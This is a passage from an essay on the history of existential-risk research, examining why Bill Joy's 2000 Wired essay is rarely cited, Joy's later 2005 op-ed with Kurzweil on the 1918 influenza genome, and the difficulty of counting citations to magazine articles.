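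The chapter could easily have placed Joy in its earlier part on "concerned scientists", who warned the public about dangers arising from their own fields. That part runs from the atomic physicists through Rachel Carson and Carl Sagan to Rees. Joy, a computer designer alarmed by what faster computers would make possible, fits the description at least as well as Rees, a cosmologist who wrote mostly about biology and physics.

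Beard and Torres also misdate the founding of the Singularity Institute to 2005 instead of 2000. With the correct date, 2002 looks more like the year when people who were already organized gained a definition of existential risk than like the beginning of the field.

Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, do not mention Joy. They trace the "true foundation" of the subject to scientists and philosophers who worked during and just after the Second World War. They use the Doomsday Clock as their guide, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it judges the world to be to catastrophe. They cite Drexler for the threat from nanotechnology.

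Rachel Bronson, then head of the *Bulletin*, and SJ Beard, who worked at the Cambridge centre, wrote this history, and Rees, who co-founded the centre, was one of the book's editors. These ties matter, though they are not improper, and the atomic scientists would deserve a large place in any history. But Joy's essay, unlike the *Bulletin* and the Cambridge centre, has no successors to remember it. The omission can't be due to ignorance of the essay, since Beard also co-wrote the history that calls it famous.

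Critics of the field start from much the same early work as its members. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) call Bostrom's 2002 paper "foundational" but object that his definition excludes genocide, that his lists leave little room for argument, and that he treats remaining human as a kind of failure. The chapter does not mention Joy, although his essay would have supported the last objection, since he too wanted people to remain human. However, Schuster and Woods were criticizing the field as it then existed, and Bostrom's definition was still in use.

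Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) begins much earlier, with the Enlightenment. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he presents the recognition that humanity could go extinct as a turning point in the history of ideas. In a history that long, any magazine article from 2000 is a small, late part. *Elites Against Extinction*, Harper's 2021 review of Moynihan's book, opens with an article on the doomsday argument that Bostrom published in 1999, before Joy's essay.

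Joy probably has his largest role in Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024), which follows the idea of human extinction from the ancient Greeks to the present. A 2023 Salon article, apparently also by Torres, describes four abrupt changes in how people have thought about extinction since the mid-nineteenth century, three of them in the past 80 years. The book's chapter titles suggest what these changes were. "'Till Entropy Death Do Us Part" must be about the discovery that the universe is running down, "The Invention of Omnicide" about nuclear weapons, and "Nature Wants to Kill Us" about asteroids and volcanoes. The chapter on the most recent change is titled "The Perfection of Evil".

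That title almost certainly comes from Joy, who wrote that humanity was on the cusp of "the further perfection of extreme evil". It doesn't show how much influence Torres attributes to the essay. But Joy's greater prominence here than in the other histories makes sense, because Torres groups these chapters under the heading "Existential Moods", and an essay that contributed no definition or method could still have changed how people felt about the future.

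### What Joy did after the essay

These histories give Joy's essay short entries partly because it left researchers little to work on. Bostrom's paper gave them a definition to dispute and a classification to extend, and Freitas's study gave them numbers to check. Joy's main recommendation was that some research should stop, but he did not say which.

Specialists who wanted a source for a particular danger also had better ones than Joy's essay. Kurzweil wrote in his reply that the warnings were "not entirely new" and had attracted attention because of Joy's credibility. Max More complained in his Extropy Institute article that Joy had neglected earlier work. This held a magazine essay to the standard of a scientific paper, but academics do apply that standard when they choose what to cite.

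Near the end of the essay, Joy says he had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up these dangers as an extension of its work with the Pugwash conferences. He thought Pugwash had begun about 15 years too late to control nuclear weapons, and he did not want to repeat the delay. Pugwash was a good model, since Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with essential background work for the treaties on nuclear testing (1963), nuclear proliferation (1968) and biological weapons (1972). No such series seems to have followed Joy's proposal. A regular conference would also have produced papers and given people a reason to cite his essay.

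Joy kept talking about the subject for some time. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Walker introduced him as the author of an article that had "ignited worldwide discussion" and asked him to explain nanotechnology and molecular electronics. But Joy left Sun in 2003, and in 2005 he became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a California venture capital firm, where his job was to choose technologies to invest in.

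Joy returned to the theme of his essay in October 2005, in a *New York Times* opinion article written with Kurzweil and titled "Recipe for Destruction". Researchers had just reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and its complete genome was in a public database. Kurzweil and Joy called publishing the genome extremely foolish. They described it as the design of a weapon of mass destruction and argued that making and releasing the virus would be easier than building an atomic bomb. They wanted scientific organizations to agree internationally to limit such publications, and a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defenses against viruses.

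This was much narrower than the relinquishment Joy had asked for in 2000. He now objected to publishing one document but would let genetics research continue, which is very close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. It also avoids Rees's objection that scientists can't tell in advance which discoveries will be dangerous, since everybody knew what the 1918 virus had done. Joy was also now asking for a defense, although his essay had rejected shields in all three fields.

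By 2005, Joy had moved most of the way towards his critics' position. He favored withholding a dangerous design while speeding up the protection against it. Bostrom had recommended the same for biology in 2002, but Kurzweil had been arguing for something similar since 2000 and is the more likely influence. A few months later, Kleiner Perkins announced a $200 million fund for companies working on pandemics and biological defense.

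The influenza genome stayed public despite the 2005 article, but the article is probably one reason *Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions Joy. The book's index lists him on only two pages, one of which it also lists for Kurzweil and for the publication of the influenza genome.

### Counting citations to a magazine article

A citation count for Joy's essay would be hard to compile and even harder to interpret. Databases are best at counting links between journal articles, most of which have a standard identification number. In an online copy of Matheny's reference list, many of the journal articles appear only as these numbers, which a computer can match without error. Joy's essay appears as a line of text that names *Wired Magazine* as the source. Another author might write *Wired*, add the issue number, or cite a copy on a website, and a program could easily count these as different works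 or miss them.

The choice of database also matters. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a search of Scopus, a large index of scientific journals, found about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 and 100. They then searched for "human extinction" in JSTOR, an archive mainly of the humanities and social sciences, and got 66,809 results. That is more than 600 times the Scopus count, too large a difference to reflect the number of scholars interested in the subject. JSTOR searches the full text of articles, and it probably counted many that contain the two words separately, since the same search found only 43,926 results for "genocide". Such differences especially affect an essay like Joy's, which came out in a magazine and appealed to readers in many fields.

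Even an accurate citation count would mix very different uses of the essay. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the essay first interested 50 researchers in extinction and five of them later cited it. Suppose another 50, whom it had not influenced, all cited it as a familiar example of alarm about technology. The less important use would then account for ten times as many citations.

A count could still show which fields kept reading the essay. In 2017 Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach included it in *Emerging Technologies: Ethics, Law and Governance*, an academic collection. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had earlier reprinted Brown and Duguid's first reply. The essay may therefore have had more academic readers in technology policy than in existential-risk research, so a combined total would exaggerate its importance to existential-risk research.

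A missing citation is informative when the author had an obvious reason to include it. In 2002 Bostrom listed a *Discover* article alongside Joy's, so reluctance to cite popular magazines doesn't explain why he named other sources for his arguments. Posner apparently came to the subject through Kurzweil's book and may have left Joy out only because he had not read *Wired*.
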